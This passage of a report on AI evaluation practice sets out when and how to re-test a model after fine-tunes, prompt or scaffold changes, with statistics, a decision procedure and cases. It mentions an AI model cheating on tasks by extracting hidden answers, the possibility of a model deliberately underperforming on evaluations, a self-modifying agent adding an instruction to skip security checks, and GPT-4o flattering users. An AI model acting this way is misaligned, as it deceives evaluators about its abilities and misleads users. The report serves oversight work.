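Halving the tolerance takes four times as many tasks. Re-checking a model far from the threshold therefore takes far fewer tasks than re-checking one close to it, and for some close models a convincing re-check would need more good tasks than anyone has written. The developer also needs more tasks if the model's score has truly risen. With a tolerance of 3 points, a true rise of 1 point leaves a margin of only 2, which increases the number of tasks needed from 760 to about 1,700.

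A re-check needs still more tasks when it covers several risks. If it covers four with 80% power each, and the results are independent, a harmless change passes all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising the power to 95% increases this to 81%, but a tolerance of 3 points then requires about 1,320 tasks for each risk.

A rough measurement can be enough when other evidence shows that the margin is wide. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR judged that model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, meaning that the model completes tasks that take a skilled person that long half the time. The true value could have been anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. But METR had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the risks it was assessing, and it found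 no critical changes in the new model's tools, design or training incentives.

If tasks are scarce, running each one several times helps. In one of Miller's calculations for a 198-question test, giving each model ten tries at each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition averages out random variation in a model's answers to a given question, but it can't make up for having too few different questions.

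Similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If a suite contains the same break-in written in five programming languages, a model that learns the trick may solve all five. Miller calls such groups clusters and calculates the standard error by first adding up the changes within each group. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. In Kaplan's follow-up, using several wordings of each question multiplied the variance by up to three. If clustering tripled the variance in the hacking example, the standard error would rise from 2.3 to 4.0 points and the upper bound from 6.8 to 9.7. The fine-tuned version would then fail a tolerance of 8 with the same scores.

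### Rare behaviour

The formula for the standard error breaks down when a test finds no failures at all, because it gives an error of zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, and for reasonably large n it is close to

p = 3 / n.

A model that never misbehaves in 50 runs could still misbehave almost 6% of the time. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

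One or two failures can also decide the result when the limit is strict. If Reynolds's law firm finds one defective memo in 200, the upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below its limit of 3%. With two defective memos, the upper bound is 3.11%. Reynolds treats two defects as unresolved, because a larger sample might show that the true rate is below 3%. Unless an untraceable citation survives the review, the assistant fails only if the lower bound exceeds 3%.

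Comparing two small rates is even harder. Distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, according to Kaplan's follow-up. That number could triple if the replies come from several wordings of the same questions. Many researchers use the same eight questions to detect emergent misalignment, which is far too few for this comparison, however many times they ask each one.

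Instead of adding runs, a test designer can write situations in which the bad behaviour is more likely, for example by giving the model a strong reason to lie, so that a change shows up in hundreds of runs rather than thousands. The result applies to those situations and doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but it may be a better early warning.

### Changed answers behind a small net change

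In the hacking example, 22 task results changed, although the net rise was only 6 tasks. Engineers call these changes flips. The flips that matter most for a dangerous capability are the 14 newly solved tasks. On a test of refusals, they are the requests that the old model refused and the new one answers.

A flip from right to wrong is a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all tasks, which gives 8/200 = 4% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the tasks that the old model solved, which gives 8/66 = 12%. A developer who quotes a flip rate should state its denominator.

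Some flips happen by chance. Liu and Han saw 13% of outcomes change when they repeated a run with the same model and scaffold, so a flip rate of 11% in a single comparison might not reflect any change in the model. Running each task several times helps to separate chance flips from those caused by a change in the model.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) did this with two updates to small open models. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, and Cacioli counted a question as changed only if the difference was too large to be ordinary variation.

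| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Net change in average score | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions that improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that got worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |

The changes clustered by subject. Llama got worse at physics while improving in law, economics and psychology, and Qwen got worse only at law. The evidence for Qwen's declines is weaker, because randomly swapping the two versions' labels could produce as many. Both updates were new releases of the whole model, and such releases probably change more answers than a light fine-tune.

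Cacioli also checked how well a single attempt at each question would have detected changes in the Llama pair. It missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were unreliable. Three attempts per question would have made the individual results fairly dependable.

The individual results are therefore worth checking even when the average is steady. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that negative flips were more common when an update brought a smaller overall gain, which is when a developer is most likely to assume that little has changed.

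A developer who could predict which answers will flip could save effort by re-running only those questions. Sheng and Lu tested ways to predict this on six updates to small open models, using measures such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two versions rated the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between versions often added more on harder mathematics and programming. No measure was best for every task or update. A developer could use these predictions to choose extra questions, but would still need a broad sample.

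Reading the transcripts of the newly solved tasks is usually a better use of time, and experts can read fourteen in a day or two. If most of the new successes involve the same skill, such as taking over an administrator's account, the model may have acquired a specific ability that isn't visible in a 3-point average gain.

### Small subsets and tests that no longer work

A re-check often uses part of a larger benchmark to save time. A random subset gives an unbiased estimate of the full score, and the formula above gives the size needed. If the benchmark's tasks come in clusters, Miller recommends drawing whole clusters, so that the subset shows how closely tasks in the same cluster are related.

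A re-check on a subset of tasks measures the overall average more precisely than it measures individual skills. If the 200 hacking tasks cover four skills with 50 tasks each, the standard error for one skill is about 4.7 points. Even if the re-check found no net change in that skill, the upper bound on the rise would be 7.7 points. The developer could rule out a rise of 8 points but not a rise of 5, so it shouldn't claim that each skill stayed the same.

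Dropping tasks that seem uninformative is also risky, because a new ability would show up on questions that the reference model never gets right. In Cacioli's study, more than half the questions didn't distinguish the two versions, because both always got them right or both always got them wrong. Of the remaining questions, the other version did reliably better on more than a third of those that Llama 3 had answered correctly no more than about 20% of the time. A re-check for dangerous capability should therefore keep plenty of tasks that are too hard for the reference model.

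After choosing those tasks, the developer has to run the reference model on them again before comparing it with the new one, because the run used to choose them understates what the reference model can do. Suppose the reference model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the developer keeps the 80 or so that it failed in one run. If the same model tries those again, it will solve about 16, and its score will appear to improve from 0% to 20%.

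A benchmark is saturated when the reference model solves nearly all of it. If that model scores 97%, no successor can score more than 3 points higher, so a re-check that allows a 5-point rise would pass any model. Saturation can also be partial. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were meant to take a person 16 hours or longer, so the suite can barely distinguish models beyond that point. Behaviour tests have the same weakness. In Kaplan's follow-up, 97% of the replies from the reasoning model trained on correct advice already had the top rating, so the ratings could show little difference near the top of the scale.

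Test tasks that leak into the training data can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. If the answers to a hacking test leak, the new model scores higher without being any more dangerous, and the developer may run an unnecessary full evaluation. Leaked safety tests are worse, because the model can learn the approved answers while behaving as before everywhere else. Reynolds asks for leakage checks and for whole families of questions to be kept out of development. A developer can also write new tasks after the training data is final. If the score rises on the old tasks but not on equally difficult new ones, leakage is a likely cause.

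A test can become less reliable through repeated use even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer makes 20 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which truly misbehaves 3 points more often than the reference model. The developer tests them all on the same suite, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and keeps the version with the best result. If the errors are independent, that version will on average appear to misbehave 1.4 points less than the reference, with an upper bound of about +2.5. It would pass a tolerance of 3 points, though none of the 20 versions should. Re-running a failed test until it passes causes a similar problem. A change right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

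The developer should use one set of tasks to choose between versions and a separate set for the final decision. The second set has to stay unused until the developer has settled on a version, and the standard for passing should get stricter after each failed attempt. Even private tasks will gradually become less informative if the developer responds to every result, so a suite needs a steady supply of new ones.

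### AI graders and scoring rules

AI models grade many of these tests, and their random mistakes matter less than one might expect. In Kaplan's first study, the grader gave the same answer the same rating 86% of the time and was never off by more than one point. This inconsistency accounted for 8% of the variance in a comparison. In the follow-up, it accounted for between 2% and 16%, and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness. A developer in that position would gain more from adding questions than from paying for a better grader.

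Changing the grader between the two runs is more serious. In Kaplan's first study, a second AI judge rated answers 0.36 points lower on average than the main judge, which is more than the 0.3 points Kaplan allowed for equivalence. If the main judge had rated the model before the change and the second judge had rated it afterwards, the model would have appeared to get worse even if its answers had not changed. A developer that updates its grader should therefore regrade the reference model's answers with the new version.

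If the same grader scores both versions, a consistent bias largely cancels out. It won't cancel if the change to the model alters how much the bias affects the scores, for example if the grader gives higher scores to confident answers and fine-tuning has made the model sound more confident. People should read a sample of the graded answers from both versions, especially where the grade changed.

The scoring rules also need to stay fixed, because results can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

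| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures describe the same model. If a developer had counted cheating as failure for the reference model but excluded cheating attempts for a new version, the time horizon could have risen more than sixfold even if the model had not changed. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

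Even with a fixed rule for scoring cheating, a comparison can be unfair. If fine-tuning makes a model cheat more, counting cheating as failure lowers its score even though its ability is the same or better. The developer should report the cheating rate next to the score and calculate the change in score under each reasonable rule. If the conclusion depends on the rule, the re-check is inconclusive. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to keep them the same.

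A re-check also needs a rule for unfinished answers. In most of the follow-up's experiments, when the reasoning model ran out of tokens before answering, the software discarded the attempt and tried again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the change, which seemed to show up more in the longest chains of reasoning. Counting how often each version fails to finish is easy and doesn't depend on a grader.

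### Results that should lead to a full evaluation

The clearest case for a full evaluation is a lower bound above the tolerance, because the increase is then almost certainly too large. If only the upper bound is above the tolerance, as in the hacking example with a tolerance of 5 points, the developer can first try a larger re-check. It should decide the new size in advance and treat a second inconclusive result as a reason for a full evaluation. Adding tasks until the upper bound falls below the tolerance would be another way of re-running a test until it passes.

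Some results call for a full evaluation even if the average stays within the tolerance. They include a cluster of new successes in a skill that the threshold depends on, a first success on a task that no earlier configuration had solved, and a single confirmed breach of a red line. A stored attack that now gets through the safeguards also calls for one if the release depends on those safeguards, unless the developer withdraws the change.

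A lower score can be as worrying as a higher one. Suppose the fine-tuned version had solved 48 of the 200 tasks instead of 72, a drop of 9 points from the reference model. It would easily pass a non-inferiority test. But fine-tuning for a friendlier tone shouldn't make a model that much worse at hacking, so the test may no longer be measuring what the model can do. The new version may be refusing more tasks, running out of tokens or failing to use a tool because its format has changed. It may also need different prompts. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troubling possibility, in which a model with very dangerous hacking skills deliberately underperforms and evaluators classify it as a moderate risk.

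The developer should look for the ordinary causes first, by reading transcripts, counting refusals and checking the tools. If it finds one, it can fix the problem and repeat the re-check on both models. If it can't explain the fall in scores, it needs a full evaluation with fresh elicitation, including fine-tuning the model to perform as well as it can on the tasks. The same applies to a change in how often the model recognises that it is being tested, because the two versions' scores on behaviour tests can't then be compared.

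Problems with the test itself can also determine the decision. If two runs of the reference model differ by more than the tolerance, or a configuration known to be stronger scores no higher, the developer has to repair the re-check before drawing any conclusion from it. If the reference model, run again with current methods, exceeds the upper bound from its own full evaluation, the old verdict was too optimistic, and the developer has to re-evaluate both the model already in use and the new version.

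## A decision procedure, applied to three changes

A developer that updates its products every few days needs a routine for deciding how much to test, one that its staff can follow in an afternoon and that someone else can check months later. Two older fields, medical devices and security software, already have such routines because companies in both also keep changing products that an independent body has examined.

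### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers want to retrain as they collect more data. Since the end of 2022, the law has let them submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without applying again.

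The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data and retrain, test and release the software, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address those risks. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes, each linked to its own test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on more scans of the same kind or to accept images from a new make of scanner, but it can't use a plan to change what the device is for.

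Before each update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether its staff followed the protocol. If so, it records the change and goes ahead. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the plan lists it but the new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation. It can't lower the pass mark on its own, because changing the plan generally also needs the FDA's approval. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may face seizure of its products or an injunction.

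### Minor and major changes in security certification

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product against a list of security claims, a national authority issues a certificate, and other member countries recognise it. The next patch creates an uncertified version. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that maintains the scheme's rules (CCDB), explains how an existing certificate can cover the new version.

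The developer writes an impact analysis in five steps:

1. Identify the certified version and the evidence behind its certificate.
2. Describe every change since then.
3. Work out which pieces of evidence each change affects.
4. Update that evidence, repeating tests where necessary.
5. Conclude whether the overall effect on the evidence is minor or major.

The national authority reviews the analysis and makes the final decision. After a minor change, the certificate extends to the new version. After a major one, independent evaluators have to re-examine the product, though they reuse any earlier results that still apply.

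Whether a change is "minor" depends on its effect on the evidence and has little to do with how much code changed. CCDB warns that a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on its assurance, while a widespread change may have none. It gives examples of minor and major changes but no fixed method for telling them apart, and it puts bug fixes in neither group because their effects are so unpredictable. Anthropic's fix of 26 March, which made Claude Code forgetful, would be an example of a bug fix with unpredictable effects.

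The scheme also provides for a "re-assessment", in which the laboratory tests an unchanged product against attacks discovered since the first report. Extending a certificate after minor changes gives no assurance against these attacks.

### When nobody can trace a change's effects

The third step of the impact analysis depends on tracing each security function to particular parts of the program, which a firewall's developer can do with design documents. If a patch changes only the settings menu and the connections between the parts stay the same, the developer can argue that the password check works as before.

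A developer can't argue this way about a fine-tune. Training can adjust weights throughout the model, and no design document shows which of them make it refuse a question about nerve agents. In several of the experiments described earlier, even harmless training data weakened refusals. The effects of a new line in the system prompt are just as hard to trace, even though anyone can read the line, because it may change the model's responses in conversations its writer didn't anticipate.

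Tracing still works for the software around the model. An engineer can establish exactly what text the model receives, which tools it can reach, how many tokens it may use and which filter checks its answers. So the developer can use the Common Criteria method up to the point where text enters the model. Beyond that point, the developer should treat any claim about a change's effect as uncertain unless it has measured that effect or an earlier, more demanding test covers the claim.

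The FDA's method needs less tracing. Most of the plans the FDA has reviewed concern machine learning, and its guidance relies on measuring a device's performance against a pass mark. That suits a device with a narrow purpose, such as examining photographs of skin, because the manufacturer can test it on a representative set of new photographs. A general-purpose model has a much wider range of uses, and its most serious risks come from uses the developer forbids. Pass marks set in advance therefore work fairly well for a named skill, such as breaking into networks, but poorly for misbehaviour in general, because no set of tests covers every way a model might misbehave.

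AI developers also lack the outside judge that both systems rely on. The FDA authorises the plan, and the certification authority decides whether a change is minor. An AI developer usually makes both decisions itself, so it has to build some independence into its own procedure.

### Seven steps

The following procedure combines the impact analysis with pass marks fixed in advance.

1. Describe the change as a difference between two configurations, part by part. Leave out its purpose, which is a poor guide to its effects.
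2. List the claims that justified the last release and mark each one that the change could affect. If the weights have changed, mark them all.
3. Check the binding triggers in law, the European Code (for a developer that has signed it) and the company's own policy. These set the minimum amount of testing.
4. For each capability in doubt, compare the remaining margin with the largest plausible effect. For behaviour and safeguards, set the largest tolerable increase in failures.
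5. Choose the lightest option that can settle every marked claim: no test, a re-check, a full evaluation of one risk or a full evaluation of all of them.
6. Name the person who decides. It shouldn't be the person responsible for releasing the product on time.
7. Record the result, the reference model, the tolerance, the reasons and any finding that would reverse the decision.

The table gives a starting point for the second and fifth steps. Particular cases will differ.

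| Change | Capability claims | Behaviour claims | Safeguard claims | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary data | In doubt, unless a worst-case fine-tune covered them | In doubt | In doubt | Re-check of all three |
| Fine-tuning on hacking, biology or similar material | In serious doubt | In doubt | In doubt | Full evaluation of that risk, re-check of the others |
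| Distillation into another model | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | Full evaluation, unless the new model is clearly much weaker |
| Quantisation | Probably hold | In doubt | In doubt | Re-check of behaviour and refusals |
| New system prompt | Hold if evaluators searched hard for good prompts | In doubt | In doubt | Re-check of behaviour and refusals |
| New scaffold with the same tools and limits | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | Re-check of all three |
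| A tool that lets the model act in a new way | In serious doubt | In doubt | In doubt | Full evaluation of every risk the tool affects |
| Larger token budget than evaluators allowed | In serious doubt for long tasks | In doubt | In doubt | Full evaluation of risks that involve long tasks |
| Smaller thinking budget | Probably hold | In doubt | In doubt | Re-check of behaviour and refusals |
| Removal of an output filter | Hold | Hold | In serious doubt | New attacks on the remaining safeguards |
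| Better scaffold or attack published by outsiders | In doubt | Usually hold | In doubt | New test of the unchanged model |

The last column doesn't include "no test" because skipping tests should be rare. It is reasonable when the change does not alter what the model receives, what it can do or what screens its answers. A developer can check part of this by replaying recorded sessions through the old and new software and comparing the text that reaches the model. The replay has to include unusual sessions, since Anthropic's bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

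A decision not to test deserves at least as much independent scrutiny as a decision to run a full evaluation, because a skipped test leaves no evidence of what it would have found, whereas everyone can see the money spent on an unnecessary evaluation.

### A fine-tune on customer-service letters

Suppose a developer fully evaluated a model in March. On the hacking tasks, the capability threshold is 60% and the model's upper bound was 42%, a margin of 18 points. The evaluators let the model read files and use 10 million tokens for each task, but not run programs. In every other dangerous field, the model was far below the threshold. The developer also relied on the model refusing harmful requests and giving ordinary users honest advice.

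In May, the developer fine-tunes this model on ten thousand customer-service letters. Nothing else about the configuration changes, but every claim goes on the list because the weights are new. The fine-tune is too small to meet any trigger based on computing power. The developer can't yet tell whether the policies triggered by a gain in capability require a full evaluation.

The 18-point margin looks ample, because letters about late deliveries contain nothing about hacking and are unlikely to raise the hacking score by anywhere near that much. The developer chooses a re-check with a tolerance of 8 points, which leaves 10 points of margin.

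Suppose the hacking results match the earlier 200-task example, where the score rose by 3 points and the upper bound on the rise was 6.8 points. The fine-tuned model's upper bound is 42 + 6.8 = 48.8%, so the old verdict still applies. The developer also re-checks behaviour and refusals, and has a red-teamer try new attacks. If those results are also within their tolerances, the head of evaluations can approve the release, and the March model remains the reference.

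The same result would not have been enough if the old bound had been 55%. The developer should also reconsider if a tenth of the letters turn out to come from a technical help desk and include instructions for getting past lost passwords. That material bears directly on the threshold, so the developer would no longer have reason to expect a small effect. If an attack newly gets past the safeguards, the developer should stop the release whatever the hacking score, at least until it has retrained the model and tested it on fresh attacks.

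Much of this reasoning would be the same for the next customer's letters, so the FDA's approach fits best here. The developer could write one plan that covers fine-tunes on up to, say, twenty thousand letters with no technical or laboratory content, and that sets the tests and pass marks. A fine-tune within those limits would need only the re-check, and any other would go back to the first step.

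### A new system prompt

In June, the product team adds two sentences to the March model's system prompt: "Answer in three sentences or fewer. Be direct and don't lecture." The weights, tools and limits stay the same.

The developer can leave the hacking claim off the list, because the March evaluators already searched hard for prompts that bring out the model's best performance. Claims about behaviour and refusals stay on it. Binding triggers probably won't apply unless the company's own policy promises more.

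The model might omit a necessary warning because it treats the warning as a lecture. To test for this, the developer writes 300 questions whose answers need a warning, such as how to use slug pellets in a garden with a dog. The developer decides to accept a rise of at most 3 percentage points in how often the model omits the warning. The model omits it 6 times (2%) with the old prompt and 27 times (9%) with the new one, so the change fails with a rise of 7 points.

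A full evaluation would be a waste of time here, because the developer can withdraw two sentences in minutes. The team adds a third sentence telling the model to keep safety warnings even if the answer runs long. It then tests the revised prompt on 300 new questions, since it used the first set to find the problem. This time the model omits 5 warnings with the old prompt and 6 with the revised one. The results differ on 9 questions, which puts the upper bound on the increase in omitted warnings at about 2 percentage points, within the tolerance. Refusals also hold steady, so the named decision-maker approves the prompt.

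Other prompt changes would need more testing. If the team deleted a sentence that forbids refunds above a certain amount, it would be removing a safeguard, so someone would have to try to get large refunds from the model. If the team told the model to assist professional security testers and assume that every request was legitimate, the developer would have to run a full evaluation of misuse for hacking. The capability claim would also return to the list if the original evaluators had tried only a basic prompt.

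### An agent that can run code

In September, the developer wants to sell the March model as an agent. The new scaffold lets the model write programs, run them, read the results and try again, with 100 million tokens per task instead of 10 million.

Tracing helps here because the weights are unchanged. The developer can list what the agent can do that the old configuration couldn't, and check each safeguard against the list. For example, a filter that screens messages to the user may not screen a program that the agent writes and runs. The hacking claim is in serious doubt, as are the claims about human oversight and about any other danger that computation could increase.

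A signatory of the European Code would need a full process before release, though other policies may not require one. The narrow margin below the threshold is a separate reason for a full process. The 42% bound applied to 10 million tokens. AISI found that a tenfold increase in tokens improved performance on its simulated attacks by up to 59%, and the same proportional gain would raise 42% to about 67%. This estimate is crude because AISI used different models and tasks, but it exceeds the threshold even before accounting for code execution.

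Liu and Han found that changing the scaffold usually made little difference, but all three of their scaffolds could already run code. This agent gains that ability for the first time, so their finding does not answer the point above.

The developer should run a full evaluation of all the risks, since code execution could affect several of them. A re-check would very likely find a rise above 8 points, and the developer would then have to run the full evaluation anyway. The developer can reuse the March results on written biology questions, which don't involve tools. Whoever approved the original model, such as a safety committee, should decide whether to release the changed one.

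Suppose the agent's best hacking score is 45%, and the evaluators add 9 points to account for the limited number of tasks and for future methods, giving a new upper bound of 54%. If the other results are also acceptable, the developer can release the agent, but its margin has shrunk from 18 points to 6.

This affects the customer-service fine-tune, which passed its re-check in May. If the developer puts the fine-tuned weights into the agent, the sum is 54 + 6.8 = 60.8%, just over the threshold. The true figure could be higher, because nobody has tested whether fine-tuning adds more in the new scaffold than in the old one. Each change was acceptable alone, but the combination needs its own decision. Under a 2024 FDA draft, manufacturers of other devices should likewise explain how one modification may affect another, according to Clinical Pathways' *New Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change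 Control Plans for Medical Devices*.

A lighter re-check of the agent would have been enough if the March evaluators had already used 100 million tokens and a scaffold at least as good as the new one. The developer would then only have to confirm that the product didn't outperform the evaluators' setup. This is a good reason to test planned features early. A re-check would also be enough if the developer kept the old token budget and left out code execution.

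If the agent could keep its programs and notes from one task to the next, it would go on changing its own configuration after the full evaluation, so the evaluation would cover less than it seems to. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system in which one agent rewrites another's instructions. Tasks that involved faulty security certificates led the system to add a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A procedure that starts with a proposal would have missed this change, because no developer had proposed it.

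The simplest remedy is to erase the agent's storage after each task. If the product depends on memory, the developer can limit what the agent saves, much as the FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for updates that software makes automatically. For example, an agent might be free to save programs that query the order database but need a person's approval to save a new instruction to itself. The developer would then re-check a well-used copy at fixed intervals, because a fresh copy lacks what the agent has saved.

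### How small changes add up

If the developer allows each update to score up to 5 points above the previous version, four updates can each pass and together raise the score by 20 points, exceeding an 18-point margin.

Comparing every version with the March model prevents this. If the tolerance is 8 points above that model, a first update that adds 5 points passes, and a second that adds another 5 fails because the total is now 10. The 8 points cover all the updates together, so the developer should record how many are left.

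Both older systems have a rule to this effect. CCDB counts a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is major, and its *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese translation of a later version of its rules, adds that a series of extensions to one certificate can add up to a major change. In IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, Japan's certification body says that after repeated changes, developers must check both the difference from the last version and the total difference from the product originally certified. An AI developer has good reason to make both comparisons, because the first shows which update caused a rise and the second determines whether the latest version may be released.

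The FDA deals with the problem when a company seeks clearance for a device by showing it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version that has passed only the manufacturer's tests can't serve as the comparison until the FDA has cleared it in a submission of its own.

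Behaviour needs the same treatment. If each of six prompt changes makes the assistant omit warnings 2 percentage points more often, each version would pass a 3-point tolerance against its predecessor, but the last would omit warnings 12 points more often than the model the developer originally approved.

But after a year of updates, the scaffold and prompts used for a fixed reference may look nothing like the current product's, which makes it hard to work out what caused a difference in results. The developer will also run out of allowance, perhaps through a series of changes that each improved the product. That is a reason to renew the reference with a full evaluation. Moving the reference to the latest version without one would bring back the original problem.

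### When to renew the reference model

A changed version should become the reference for later changes only after a full evaluation. In the example, the agent replaced the March model as the reference after a full evaluation gave it its own verdict, just as a newly certified product becomes the new baseline under Common Criteria. The fine-tuned model did not become the reference because it had passed only a re-check.

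The new reference need not cover every risk. If a developer fully evaluates only hacking after a change, the new version becomes the reference for hacking, and the older version remains the reference for biology and the other risks. The developer then has to record which version is the reference for each risk, or someone will eventually compare a biology score with one from a version that never had a full biology evaluation.

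Several events should lead to a new full evaluation even if no single update calls for one:

- The updates have used up the allowance.
- A better scaffold or attack has raised the reference model's own upper bound, so the remaining margin is smaller than the developer thought.
- The product has a new purpose or new users that the original evaluators didn't consider.
- The reference model now solves nearly all the test tasks, so they can't reveal an increase.
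- The developer has reached a date that it fixed in advance.

The better scaffold or attack calls for the equivalent of re-assessment in security certification. If it leaves the developer uncertain about only one risk, the developer can re-test that risk alone. If the new test reduces the margin to less than the 8-point tolerance, the developer also has to re-examine updates that already passed.

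A full evaluation of an AI model should expire after six months, which would match the European Code's interval for the most capable models and the longest gap between Anthropic's reports. A Common Criteria certificate can last for years, and in Japan a successful re-assessment extends it by five years by default if the developer publishes the result, according to IPA. That is far too long for an AI model, given how much outsiders' methods can improve in a year. A re-check shouldn't extend the six-month deadline. Under IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, approval of a minor change likewise leaves the certificate's expiry date unchanged. If the developer fully evaluated a model on 1 March, the next full evaluation is due by 1 September, even if an update passed its re-check in late August.

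Until then, the developer has to keep the reference model in working order, along with its scaffold, prompts, tools and test software, because a re-check runs the old and new configurations side by side. If an engineer deletes the old scaffold, or a supplier shuts down a tool the scaffold used, the developer may be left with only the old scores. It then has to either rebuild the missing part and show that the scores come out as before, or fully evaluate the next version.

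## Cases in which developers had to choose

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it had a set of routine tests, an earlier version to compare with, and experts who tried out each candidate by hand. The new version did well on the tests, but some of the experts had doubts. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it four days later.

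OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update combines many small adjustments to the training, which staff often test separately first. The update it examines included fresher data, better use of memory, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI counts this as a safety concern, partly because so many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

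Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. The automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the model. OpenAI's researchers were studying problems close to sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. Expert testers didn't name sycophancy, but some worried about the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these concerns outweighed the good test results, and it chose to release the model.

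A few hundred conversations in which users describe a bad plan and ask for approval, run on the old and new versions, would probably have revealed the flattery. Ten times as many users in the A/B test would only have measured more precisely whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with. A full evaluation of weapons and hacking skills would probably have found nothing wrong, since flattering users doesn't make a model better at either. OpenAI blames tests that weren't "broad or deep enough", but the lack of breadth seems to have mattered more.

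OpenAI reduced the damage with a new system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It added sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and promised to give hand-testing more weight. It also said it would announce minor updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

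The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence matters most, because better tests wouldn't help if managers could still overrule any warning not backed by a measurement. But it doesn't specify how strong testers' concerns must be to stop a launch. A developer could add a rule that when a tester reports a vague problem, someone must write a test for it before the release.

### Grok's new instructions, July 2025

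On 7 July 2025, xAI changed its Grok chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X, without changing the underlying model. The company updated code that runs before a post reaches the model, according to its statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the update put an outdated instruction into the system prompt and that Grok began to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. Grok made antisemitic remarks, called itself "MechaHitler", and made some Nazi references without any prompting from users.

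The faulty code ran for 16 hours. xAI paused Grok's public replies on the evening of 8 July, but people could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. One of the instructions that xAI blamed began "You tell it like it is", which a reviewer could easily read as a harmless request to be frank.

xAI has standard checks for changes to the bot, according to its statement as reposted on *Groks instructies*, but they didn't prevent this failure. Repeating the model's original evaluation wouldn't have prevented it either, however thorough that was, because the weights were the same and the fault lay in the text around them. Even a re-check of the new configuration could have missed it if the questions came without a surrounding conversation, since Grok was copying the other posts in a thread.

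A suitable test would have been to replay a few hundred real threads, some of them hateful, through the old and new code. The outdated instruction would have been visible in the text sent to the model, before anyone graded any answers.

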